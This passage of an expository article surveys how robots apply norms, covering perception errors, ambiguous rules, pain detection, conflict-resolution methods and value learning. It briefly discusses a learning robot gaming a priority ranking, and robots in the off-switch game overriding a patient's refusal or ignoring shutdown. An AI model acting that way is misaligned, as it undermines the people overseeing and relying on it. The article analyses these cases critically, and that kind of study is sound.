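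To see how much these errors mattered, the researchers gave the same planner the simulator's true positions, and its compliance rose from 64.7 to 93 percent. They attribute the 28-point difference to perception, although it includes errors in predicting the push as well as in seeing the cube. The logic was not the main limit on compliance, since the planner reached 93 percent with the same rules.

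Waldner and colleagues recovered most of the loss with a simple change. They added a safety margin around the cube's edges, so the software treated it as larger than it is. A 4-centimetre margin raised compliance to 88.7 percent, and task success rose too, presumably because fewer violations meant fewer red signs. But the margin is too small to cover the rare 19-centimetre errors, and it makes the planner reject some legal pushes. In a tighter space, a wide margin could leave no permitted path, as happened to the robot that froze in the corridor.

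#### Repairing violations that never happened

Grounding errors also triggered the repair duty when nothing needed repair. For the agent that discards illegal pushes, the duty to leave the centre took effect 129 times. The cube was in the centre cell illegally in 61 of those cases and somewhere else in the other 68. Each false alarm changed the robot's target to the nearest legal cell, so the robot interrupted its task to correct a violation it hadn't committed. None of the compliance scores count these interruptions as failures.

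The robot also seems to have missed some real violations. The log contains 75 steps at which the ban applied and the cube was in the centre, but only 61 justified repair duties. If the software logged both rules over the same steps, the robot missed about 14 violations.

False repairs could be worse around people. A hospital robot that wrongly concludes it has bumped a patient might stop in a doorway, apologise and call a nurse.

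Whether the robot acted wrongly in such a case depends on the standard. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) separates the best choice given what an agent believes from the best choice given the facts. A robot that backs out of a cell it wrongly believes it is in chooses correctly by the first standard and wrongly by the second. An engineer needs both judgments to tell that this robot needs better sensors rather than better rules.

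Waldner and colleagues could tell the two apart because their software logs every legal decision, with the rule and the facts behind it, and they could check the log against the simulator. A hospital has no simulator to check against, so an investigator there would need cameras or witnesses to find out which logged facts were false.

### From the rule to the push

Even with perfect perception, the meaning of "in" the centre cell remains ambiguous. The cube could count as in the cell when its centre is inside the boundary, or when any part of its footprint is. The test could apply only when the cube is at rest between pushes, or also along its path. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under all four combinations.

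| What counts as being in the cell | Ignores the law | Charges for illegal pushes | Discards illegal pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube's centre, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
| Cube's centre, along the path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Any part of the cube, along the path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

A regulator who required 90 percent compliance would approve the agent in the last column under two of these readings and reject it under the other two, even though its movements are the same in all four. The agents' ranking is the same in every row, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single score. Comparing the last two rows shows that in 17.8 percent of the last-column agent's runs, the cube was clear of the centre whenever it stopped but clipped it during a push.

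These scores were calculated from earlier runs. A robot that had to keep only the cube's centre out of the cell might not score 94.8 percent, because it would plan tighter routes. Even the score under the strictest reading is approximate, because the researchers assumed the cube moved in a straight line between its positions before and after each push.

The choice of reading may also have affected what the robot did. Waldner and colleagues say the agent that discards illegal pushes had a low success rate because violations turned the sign red and froze it. But the cube's centre entered the cell illegally in only about 5 percent of that agent's runs, while 34 percent of the runs failed to reach the goal. Their explanation works only if the sign also reacted when a corner of the cube crossed the line.

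The right reading depends on the rule's purpose. If the centre cell stands for a place where someone rests their hand, any overlap at any moment matters. If it stands for a parking space reserved for wheelchairs, a robot could reasonably cut across the corner as long as it didn't stop there. The rule's wording doesn't settle this, and whoever wrote it may never have considered the question.

#### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

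People disagree in the same way about rules that contain a number. In an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, 52 programmers each wrote software to issue speeding tickets from the same sensor record of one car on an hour-long commute. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* reports that the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds, and whether to tolerate small excesses, such as those that occurred on hills when the driver had set the cruise control to the limit.

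According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. All but one said no, and that one wanted a personal back door.

Disagreement can begin even earlier, when people turn a legal text into logic. Witt and colleagues had three legally trained people encode the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act in defeasible deontic logic. On average, any two of them shared 4.27 percent of their basic terms and none of their rules. These figures overstate the disagreement, because the comparison matched strings of text and two coders can express the same idea in different words. After the researchers tidied the naming and structure, the overlap rose to 39.62 percent of terms and 16.85 percent of rules. In a second week, the coders held a two-hour meeting to agree on key terms before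 they encoded other sections, and the overlap after tidying was 84.86 percent of terms and 38.72 percent of rules. The exact figures don't mean much with only three coders, but agreeing on terms first seems well worth the time.

Waldner and colleagues want every rule for robots to specify the measurement its drafters intended. Lawyers and engineers have already done something similar for driving. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how Maierhofer and colleagues defined the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance". They used court decisions and a rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. China's drafters could do the same for "intimate contact" by publishing the test an inspector will apply. However, courts have spent decades deciding what counts as following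 too closely and have barely begun to decide such questions for robots.

### Pain, distress and dignity

None of the cube experiment's percentages would carry over to a hospital, because the experiment used one simulated task, no people and a rule with an exact boundary. The researchers also prevented the cube from rotating, to save engineering work. The planner took 12.5 seconds to choose each push, which is far too slow for a robot working next to someone who might move. The legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds of that time.

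The experiment suggests that norms about a person's inner state will be harder to apply. The simulator gives the cube's exact position, so the researchers could measure the robot's error in centimetres. There is no such exact value for a patient's pain. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* calls the patient's own report the gold standard, but many people with dementia find it hard to give one.

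Zheng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pain State Classification of Stiff Knee Joint Using Electromyogram*, tried to detect pain from muscle signals while a robot bent patients' stiff knees. The therapy is supposed to hurt a little, so the robot has to recognise moderate pain, which the researchers set at three on a numerical scale. In seven patients, their best model was right 89.1 percent of the time. But they labelled all signals as painless while the knee was being bent and as painful while the robot held it at its limit, so the model may have learned partly to tell a moving knee from a stationary one.

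A detector with 89 percent accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose it is right 89 percent of the time whether or not the patient is in pain, and she is in pain for 8 percent of a session. Out of 1,000 judgements, the detector would catch 71 of the 80 painful moments and raise 101 false alarms during the other 920. About 59 percent of its alarms would be false, slightly worse than the error rate for repair duties in the cube experiment. Zheng and colleagues' software makes eight judgements a second, so the robot would have to combine many of them before it reacted.

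Training data are another difficulty. The robot in *sEMG dataset of simulated pain-related behaviours for robotic orthopaedic shoulder rehabilitation* (Besi, Fava and colleagues, 2026) is close to the rehabilitation arm discussed throughout, since it guides people through shoulder exercises. But the 25 participants were healthy adults who acted out pain when a researcher told them to, and Besi and colleagues acknowledge that these are not true pain responses. A detector trained on the recordings could be very good at recognising acted pain without reliably recognising real pain.

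When patients can't report their pain, researchers can only compare one indirect measure with another. In *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025) had two raters assess 103 nursing-home residents with cognitive impairment, one using software that analyses faces and the other an ordinary observation scale. The raters agreed on 92.7 percent of cases without pain but only 69.1 percent of cases of mild pain. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. When the raters disagree, nothing like the simulator can show who was right, and a robot would most need to know whether to ease off when pain is mild.

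Signs of distress and unease are also hard to read. In *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) asked teams to tell from webcam videos of people's faces whether those people were watching something go wrong. One of the organisers' models scored 0.502 on a measure where 0.5 is about chance, although three teams beat at least one of the organisers' models. Faces alone may not provide enough information. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) report better results from a real-time system that combines facial movements with speech, user feedback and information about what the robot was doing. It detected robot errors faster than a system that reacts only after the fact.

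A robot can judge a person's distance more easily than the meaning of their gaze. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), an expert reviewed how a model interpreted people near a robot. The model correctly handled 14 of the 17 cases triggered by a person's distance. In the 108 cases triggered by gaze, it described the person's behaviour correctly in only 65, though it often chose a suitable action anyway.

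Dignity is harder still, because people disagree about what would violate it even when they know all the facts. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) notes that some older people might feel humiliated if a robot rather than a person helped them with intimate tasks, and that such reactions vary between cultures. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) associated robots that help patients into bed with more dignified care, but also worried about new physical risks. Their judgements depended heavily on which human relationship the robot affected, which a camera cannot measure.

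A hospital can still give its robots rules that stand in for dignity, such as knocking before entering, keeping the patient covered and asking before touching. A robot can check whether it has followed these rules about as well as it can check the position of a cube. But a patient who finds it degrading to be washed by a robot at all will still feel degraded when the robot follows them.

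## Settling conflicts between energy, social and ethical demands

Even a robot that has all its facts right can face demands that no single action satisfies. Robot ecology resolves some of these conflicts by requiring the robot to keep a reserve of charge, but the robot then recharges first even when someone needs its help.

A care robot might be low on charge when a resident calls for help. It could reach her at once through a room where someone is asleep, take a longer route along the corridor, or charge first. The risk of stranding is the probability that its battery runs out before it gets back to the charger, which would leave the next caller without help.

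| Option | Social breach | Risk of stranding | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the sleeper's room | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Along the corridor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Charge first | 0 | 0 | 20 |

### Adding up the costs

A weighted sum gives each kind of harm a price and picks the option with the lowest total:

total = 2 × breach + 10 × risk of stranding + w × delay

The case is hypothetical, as are the values 2 and 10, and w is the penalty for each minute of delay. The total penalty is 2 + 3 = 5 for going through the sleeper's room, 5 + w for taking the corridor, and 20w for charging first. Charging and the sleeper's room tie at w = 0.25, so the robot charges first when w is lower and walks through the room when w is higher.

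The robot never chooses the corridor at these weights. The corridor avoids a breach penalty of 2, but it raises the risk of stranding by 0.2, which adds 2 to the total, and the delay adds more. If the designer raises the breach penalty to 3 and sets w at 0.3, the totals are 6, 5.3 and 6, and the robot takes the corridor.

The weights determine how much of one objective can be traded for another. With these weights, avoiding one intrusion is worth 20 percentage points of stranding risk, and at the tipping point avoiding a minute's delay is worth 2.5 points. The right weight for delay depends on why the resident called, since twenty minutes matters little if she dropped a book but a great deal if she has chest pain.

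The moral assumption is that enough of any good can make up for any harm. The sum also leaves out who bears each burden. Here the sleeper loses her privacy, the caller gains time, and some future caller faces the risk that the robot will be stranded.

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare this method with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Their simplest example is a car that minimises

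J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

A larger C₂ gives a smoother ride but strays further from the path. Injuries are much harder to put into such a formula. In Noah Goodall's example, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists picks the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Each such choice would minimise harm in that crash but discourage people from wearing helmets.

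### Duties as constraints, outcomes as costs

Gerdes and Thornton represent duties as constraints. A car should avoid hitting a pedestrian however sharply it has to steer, so they would rather forbid the collision than give it a million times the weight of abrupt steering. Very large weights also cause numerical problems and may make the controller issue extreme or rapidly changing commands.

They treat traffic laws as costs rather than hard constraints, because people already treat them that way. In their simulation, an obstacle blocks a car's lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and becomes part of the blockage. If crossing a boundary only adds a cost, the car can pass when nothing is coming the other way.

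The mapping is useful, but not all duties are absolute. The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished prima facie duties, which hold unless something more important overrides them, from what a person ought to do all things considered. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) repeats Ross's example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. The person has a real duty to keep the promise but should still break it. A programmer who follows Ross could therefore reasonably give a duty a weight.

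### Ranking the demands strictly

A strict, or lexicographic, ranking orders options the way a dictionary orders words. Options are compared on the most important demand first, and the next demand is used only to break a tie. Let r₁, r₂ and so on measure how badly an option violates each demand, in order of importance. Option x beats option y if x has the lower score on the first measure where they differ.

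| Most important demand | Second | Third | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the breach | Avoid stranding | Avoid delay | Charge first |
| Avoid the breach | Avoid delay | Avoid stranding | Corridor |
| Avoid stranding | Either | Either | Charge first |
| Avoid delay | Either | Either | Sleeper's room |

Ranking the demands requires no weights, but it assumes that even the smallest difference on a higher demand outweighs any difference on a lower one. If avoiding stranding ranks first, the robot would let the resident wait all day to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of it. The designer can soften this by counting any risk below, say, 0.35 as zero. The sleeper's room and charging then tie on stranding, and the second demand decides between them. But somebody has to choose the 0.35, and that choice now determines much of what the weights did.

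Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), at the company nuTonomy, developed a more flexible ranking for self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. In a rulebook, behavior x is at least as good as behavior y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. When the rules form a single line, this is the strict ranking above. But designers can also leave two rules unranked against each other or give them equal rank. They can add violations of different rules using weights only when those rules have equal rank.

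Each rule measures how badly the car violates it, so the car can still minimise the violation when it can't comply. For a speed limit, the measure could be how long the car was speeding. For harm to people, which is an ethical violation, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies.

In one of their examples, a car must either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car stays in its lane. That seems right here, but applied strictly, the same ranking would make a car accept a terrible crash that someone else caused in order to avoid a slight bump that was its own fault.

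A learning robot might also find ways around a ranking. If charging outranks answering calls whenever the battery is low, a robot could wander until its battery is low and then ignore calls. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a learning agent that guards against this by separately counting the norms it failed to follow after causing the exception itself.

### Relaxing constraints in a set order

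Another option is to treat every norm as a constraint until that becomes impossible. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that nobody can generally guarantee that a machine will satisfy all its rules in all conditions, so designers need a justifiable way to violate some of them. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, propose this procedure:

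1. Group the rules into levels of priority.
2. Look for a path that obeys all of them.
3. If there is none, relax the lowest level and look again.
4. If that fails, relax the next level up instead, then both together, and so on up the list. Stop at the first set that works.

At each attempt, the software minimises

∫ (J(‖u‖) + pₑδₑ² + Σ pᵢδᵢ²) dt

Here J(‖u‖) is the control effort, δₑ is the slack allowed in following the desired path, and δᵢ is the amount by which the software relaxes rule i. The weights pₑ and pᵢ set the penalties for slack, so the method still uses weights, but only for rules it has already stopped enforcing. Gerdes and Thornton suggest a simpler version, in which each constraint becomes a very large penalty once the car can't satisfy them all.

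The moral assumption is that a robot may break a norm only when it can't keep them all, and that it should break the least important one first. This is closer to how people talk about rules than a weighted sum is. It also makes the limits very important, because a robot that can barely comply will do so without weighing whether doing so is worthwhile.

Suppose the care robot may not enter a sleeper's room, accept a stranding risk above 0.1, or take more than 10 minutes. No option satisfies all three constraints. If the time limit has the lowest priority, the robot relaxes it and charges first.

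If the call is an emergency, delay has the highest priority, followed by stranding and then the sleeper's privacy. Relaxing privacy alone doesn't help, because the route through the room still carries a 0.3 risk of stranding, which is over the limit. The procedure then relaxes only the stranding limit and stops, because the corridor meets the delay and privacy constraints. The robot takes the corridor, with a 0.5 risk of stranding.

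Xiao and colleagues define the better of two paths as the one whose most important violation is less important or, if those are equally important, smaller. The room and the corridor both break the stranding limit, but the room breaks it by less, so by this definition the robot should go through the room. The procedure misses that route because it stops before relaxing both limits together. Xiao and colleagues expect its result always to respect the priorities, but here it keeps to a less important rule at the expense of a more important one. An engineer could fix this by also trying the remaining sets with the same top priority and comparing the results.

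### The vacuum robot that broke its own rules

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, tested a weighted method on a simulated vacuum robot. The robot's battery holds at most 10 units, and vacuuming uses 2 per step. The robot also has 10 units of "health", which it can't regain once lost.

| Norm | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | Duty | 1 |
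| Don't interrupt people who are talking | Social | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | Safety | 200 |
| Don't injure people or let them come to harm | Moral | 40,000 |

At every step, the robot either keeps or suspends each norm, and suspending one costs its weight. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total:

Σₜ γᵗ × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a violation counts 1 percent less for each step the robot delays it. The robot had only the relevant norms in each of the four scenarios.

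- With only the cleaning duty, the robot cleaned until its battery ran down and then recharged. It left dirt on the floor in the meantime, because a flat battery would have stopped it from ever cleaning again.
- A puddle that could damage the robot was drying up. Waiting three steps cost 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 ≈ 2.97 and vacuuming cost 200, so it waited.
- Broken glass could injure a person who had a 12.5 percent chance of walking in at each step. Ignoring it for one step cost 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot vacuumed it up for 200 and took the damage.
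- In the last scenario, the robot could also warn the person, who was probably on the phone. A likely interruption cost 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass there for ever cost 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of about 104 was less than 200, so it interrupted the call and never cleaned up the glass.

The first three choices are sensible. The last is sensible only if nobody else ever comes in, and the robot's choice depends on the discount factor. If γ were 0.998, the total penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 500 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

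The method also assumes that the robot knows how likely every event is, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. The case described has only four norms and two rooms, and a nursing home would involve many more of both.

### Learning the priorities from ethicists' cases

The vacuum robot needs charge only so that it can clean. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, instead treat staying ready to act as a duty in its own right, alongside others such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, all of them prima facie duties in Ross's sense. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty takes priority in a given case, while the Andersons try to learn this from cases on which ethicists agree.

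Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the example of a patient who refuses medicine. Telling a nurse scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, while keeping quiet scores the reverse. If the ethicists say that the robot should tell the nurse, the software records the difference, +2 for harm and −2 for autonomy, as an example of a right choice. From a set of such examples, it learned that the robot should notify someone if at least one of these holds:

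- notifying does at least 1 degree better at preventing harm
- notifying does at least 3 degrees better at benefiting the patient
- notifying is at most 1 degree worse on harm, 3 degrees worse on benefit and 1 degree worse on autonomy

Suppose the medicine would only make the patient more comfortable, so notifying the nurse gains 2 degrees of benefit and loses 2 of autonomy. None of the conditions holds, so the robot accepts the refusal. If the benefit were 3 degrees, it would notify the nurse. Once harm is at stake, the robot notifies the nurse however much autonomy the patient loses. The learned principle therefore weighs benefit against autonomy but ranks preventing harm above autonomy.

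Read literally, the third condition oddly favours notifying even when notifying is slightly worse on all three duties. Such a case may never come up. The principle matches every example the ethicists supplied, so evidently none of those examples ruled out this result.

The robot scores all its possible actions, sorts them with a learned principle and carries out the best. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives the scores for one moment in an eldercare robot's day. Every action scores zero on three further duties.

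| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind about medicine | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Talk to the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify someone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

A sum with equal weights gives the first three actions the same total, but the learned principle picks the reminder. As the battery drains or the patient responds, the scores change and the robot sorts the actions again. In a scenario imagined by Anderson and Anderson, a robot called ETHEL gives priority to charging until its batteries are full enough. It then visits residents to offer help, breaks off to fetch a nurse for one who is in distress, and returns to its charger when the batteries run low. In *A Value-Driven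 Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) report building the method into both a simulated robot and a real one.

In a test of principles from four different domains, five ethicists agreed with the software on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent. This result makes the software look somewhat better than it is, because 60 percent of the questions came from cases it had learned from, and one of the five ethicists had worked on the project. The Andersons think ethicists will agree about most of what care robots do, and that robots should stay out of any area where ethicists disagree. Patients may disagree with the ethicists about when a nurse should hear about a refusal.

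### Acting without enough information

All these methods need numbers that a robot may not have. In the care robot's case, if a minute's delay has a penalty of 0.3, going through the sleeper's room is better than charging only if the risk of stranding is below 0.4. A robot with an old battery may be unable to distinguish a 0.3 risk of stranding from a 0.45 risk.

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, propose that when a robot can't estimate the consequences well enough, it should rely provisionally on a norm for that kind of situation. In one of their examples, a companion robot has to recharge overnight, but its severely depressed owner asks it to sit by the bed so that she won't "do something stupid". Staying will damage the battery, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of what might happen if the robot leaves. With a norm that puts a person in crisis before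 its own condition, the robot can decide to stay without that estimate.

Scheutz and Arnold also distinguish norms about actions from norms about states of affairs. If the norm is that the owner must not be alone, the robot can look for other ways to meet it, such as moving its charger next to the bed or phoning a relative. They don't say which norms should come first, so someone still has to rank them.

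Sometimes the robot doesn't know what a person wants. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, recommend that it treat acts nobody has mentioned as forbidden if they are sensitive, such as sharing medical information, and as permitted if they are ordinary, such as walking. Later statements then change these defaults. If a resident says "don't come into my room" and later adds "you may come in if someone has fallen", the second statement creates an exception. If she then repeats the first, the exception lapses. But a narrow ban still holds after a later, broader permission, so "you may come in" doesn't cancel an earlier "never come in while I'm asleep". This gives priority to privacy, which is probably right for a bedroom.

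#### Asking, handing over and stopping

Asking the caller how urgent the call is can be worth the delay. Suppose the care robot thinks the call is equally likely to be trivial, with a penalty of 0.05 per minute of delay, or urgent, with a penalty of 1 per minute. Without asking, its best choice is to go through the sleeper's room, for a penalty of 5. If it spends a minute asking, it will charge first after a trivial call, for a total of 21 × 0.05 = 1.05, and go through the room after an urgent one, for 5 + 1 = 6. The average is about 3.5, so it should ask. This fails if the caller can't answer, which is most likely when the call is urgent.

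Handing the job to a nurse can remove the conflict. If a nurse can reach the resident in 4 minutes, the robot can call the nurse and go to charge, with no breach, no risk of stranding and a total penalty of 4w. That beats every other option as long as the penalty per minute is below 1.25. It also becomes the top choice in all three strict rankings that charging won. The formulas can only choose among the options the planner lists, so a designer may do more good by adding a way to call a nurse than by adjusting the weights. The table should also account for the nurse's time.

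A robot can often settle a conflict with one person by talking. In one case from *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, someone is standing in a doorway the robot needs to use. The robot passes the test if it asks, proposes who goes first or persuades the person to move, and then finishes its task. It fails if it pushes through or waits forever.

Handing over control is harder at speed. Gerdes and Thornton ask whether a car that predicts a crash should return control to a driver who has been doing something else. The driver may understand the scene better than the car, but may not have time to take it in. They leave open whether final authority should lie with the person or the machine, and note that aircraft makers have done it both ways.

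Stopping works only if the robot has enough charge and time to stay where it is. A care robot that stands still while it decides uses charge and keeps the resident waiting, so it may end up both stranded and late.

### Whether the numbers hide the judgement

Critics say that weights hide moral decisions in numbers that only engineers see. Gerdes and Thornton partly agree, writing that trade-offs in a cost function "may obscure the true importance or priority of specific goals". The vacuum robot, for example, would accept a 0.4 percent chance of injuring someone to avoid one step of damage to itself. Injuring people has a weight of 40,000, so that chance carries an expected penalty of 160, while the damage carries a penalty of 200. Few people would guess that the robot would do this from the list of weights, where 40,000 looks like near-absolute protection.

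But anyone who has the list can work out the priorities it implies. Gerdes and Thornton hope that programmers, regulators and road users will discuss such priorities openly, which is possible only if someone has written them down. Strict rankings and relaxable constraints have the same problem, since their thresholds are just as easy to overlook. Zhao and colleagues score norms and goals separately in their benchmark, which avoids setting an exchange rate between them. This works for evaluating a robot, but the robot itself still has to choose when norms and goals conflict.

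The reply is convincing only if the people affected can understand the weights they are inspecting. A nursing home could translate them into sentences, such as "the robot will come through your room while you sleep if this lowers its risk of running out of power by more than 20 percentage points". Some residents would want a different number. Others would refuse to have a robot in their bedroom whatever the number, so the designer would have to make their closed door a constraint.

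## Learning the constraints from people

Few residents could say how much risk of a flat battery would justify a robot walking through their bedroom. But what people do and approve of often shows roughly what they would accept, and value learning relies on this. The Andersons' software, which learned from ethicists' verdicts, was a small-scale example of value learning.

### Working backwards from behaviour

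Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that produces a high reward, a number that scores outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for this in 2000. They also noticed that many rewards explain the same behaviour, which is the main difficulty. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other.

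Later methods narrow the choice by assuming that people are roughly rational, so that they usually take good options and occasionally take worse ones. A common version is

probability of a route ∝ e^(−cost of the route)

where the cost is the number of steps plus any penalties.

Suppose the floor of a ward has two rows of three squares. The middle square of the bottom row is a treatment bay, with a wall between it and the square above. A nurse wants to get from the left end of the bottom row to the right end. She goes round by the top row, which takes 4 steps, although walking through the bay would take only 2.

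| How the nurse regards the bay | Way round is 2 steps longer | Way round is 6 steps longer |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind it | Through | Through |
| She dislikes it as much as 3 extra steps | Round | Through |
| She may not enter it | Round | Round |

The detour is good evidence that she wants to avoid the bay, but she might do so either because it is forbidden or because she merely dislikes going through it. A robot that learned the dislike would weigh it against the delay and go through the bay whenever it was in enough of a hurry, even if a patient was undressed there.

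More observations may not help the robot tell whether the bay is forbidden or the nurse just dislikes it. According to the formula, if her dislike is equivalent to 3 extra steps, she goes round the bay 73 percent of the time, so ten detours in a row are about 23 times more likely if the bay is forbidden than if she just dislikes it. But if her dislike is equivalent to 10 steps, she goes round 99.97 percent of the time, and the robot learns almost nothing from ten detours. It would have to see what she does when the way round is very long, or ask her.

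#### What a person passed up

Constraint inference has the narrower aim of identifying what a person avoided even though it would have helped them reach their goal. In an influential version that Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published in 2020, the robot already knows what that goal is.

1. Calculate how likely each route would be if nothing were forbidden. On the ward, the direct route gets 88 percent and the way round 12.
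2. List the squares that the software could forbid, leaving out any that the person has used.
3. Forbid the square that removes the most probability from routes nobody took. Forbidding the bay removes the direct route, so the detour becomes about eight times as likely.
4. Repeat until a further ban would explain little more.

The last step stops the robot from forbidding every square it hasn't seen anyone use.

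This method can discover only constraints that people give something up to obey. If a linen cupboard leads nowhere, staying out of it doesn't lengthen anyone's route, so the robot never learns that it should stay out too. The method also depends on knowing the person's goal. If the nurse went round to say hello to a patient in the top row, the robot would wrongly conclude that the bay was forbidden. Nor does the method distinguish a forbidden square from one she dislikes, because it can explain a detour only by a ban.

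### Why an uncertain robot has a reason to accept correction

So far the nurse has behaved as if no robot were watching. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person and the robot as players in a game. Both earn the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives her a reason to teach, for example by moving more slowly than she normally would, and gives the robot a reason to watch her, ask questions and take corrections seriously.

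The same researchers later applied this idea to an off switch. Suppose the rehabilitation robot estimates a 70 percent chance that finishing the lift is good for the patient, with a value of 10, and a 30 percent chance that it is bad for her, with a value of −15. Lowering the arm has a value of 0.

- If the robot finishes the lift regardless, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- If it lowers the arm, the value is 0.
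- If it proposes the lift and lets her refuse, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

In general, with U for the unknown value of the action,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so letting a person decide is never worse, provided that she knows what is good for her. The advantage comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If it were certain that U was 10, it would expect 10 either way and would gain nothing from leaving her the choice.

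Patients also make mistakes. If this patient chooses wrongly with probability e, the value of letting her decide falls to 7 − 11.5e, which is still better than finishing regardless if e is below 39 percent. But if the robot learns more and becomes 95 percent sure that the lift is good for her, it should let her decide only if she is wrong less than about 7 percent of the time. A robot that has learned a lot about therapy and thinks its patient is confused would calculate that it should carry on.

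This is a serious defect for a care robot. In the game, the robot treats "stop" as evidence about what is good for the patient, which other evidence can outweigh. But a patient's refusal in a clinic withdraws permission even if she is mistaken about the therapy. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such a robot may also ignore a shutdown command if its designers gave it the wrong assumptions about what people could want. It therefore seems best to have the robot ask when it is uncertain, and to make stopping on request a separate constraint that learning cannot remove.

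### A push on the arm as evidence

When someone pushes a robot arm under ordinary impedance control, the arm yields and then returns to its planned path. Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan argued in 2017 that the push gives information about what the person wants, so the robot should change its plan.

Their robot scores a path by adding up weighted features, such as how high the hand is. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the rest of the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and compares the features of the two paths. It then changes each weight so that the corrected path becomes cheaper:

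new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the planned path − feature on the corrected path)

Here α sets how much the robot learns from one push.

For example, let h be the height in metres to which the rehabilitation robot lifts the patient's hand, and let the cost be θh² − 10h. The first term represents discomfort and the second the benefit of the exercise. The cost is lowest at a height of 5/θ, so when θ is 10 the robot lifts the hand to 0.5 metres. The patient pushes it down to 0.4 metres. If α is 20, θ rises to 10 + 20 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 11.8, and the next lift stops at about 0.42 metres. If the arm had yielded without updating θ, she would have had to push it down again on every repetition.

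Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who pushed a robot arm to correct it as it carried a cup across a table. The participants needed less time and effort when the robot learned from their pushes.

Pushes are hard to interpret, though. Someone who pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident, and the robot may then learn that she likes tilted cups. Bajcsy and colleagues later reduced this problem by letting each push change only one feature. If the person cares about something that isn't on the list of features, every update will be wrong. Andreea Bobu and colleagues dealt with this by making the robot learn less from a push that none of its features explains well. In rehabilitation, a patient's muscle spasm can push the arm unintentionally, and a very weak patient may be unable to push at all.

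#### Halfway to the situated approach

Physical correction gives Salehi much of what the situated approach requires. A person corrects the robot by touch while it is moving, so nobody has to write a rule about how high to lift a particular patient's hand. A push also changes what the robot is trying to do. Salehi's simulated arm lacked this ability and adjusted its stiffness and damping to save energy.

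But, as with Salehi's arm, the designer still supplies the norm, here by deciding that the robot should favor corrected paths. If the update rule had the opposite sign, the same arm with the same sensors would lift the patient's hand higher each time she pushed it down.

### Robot constitutions

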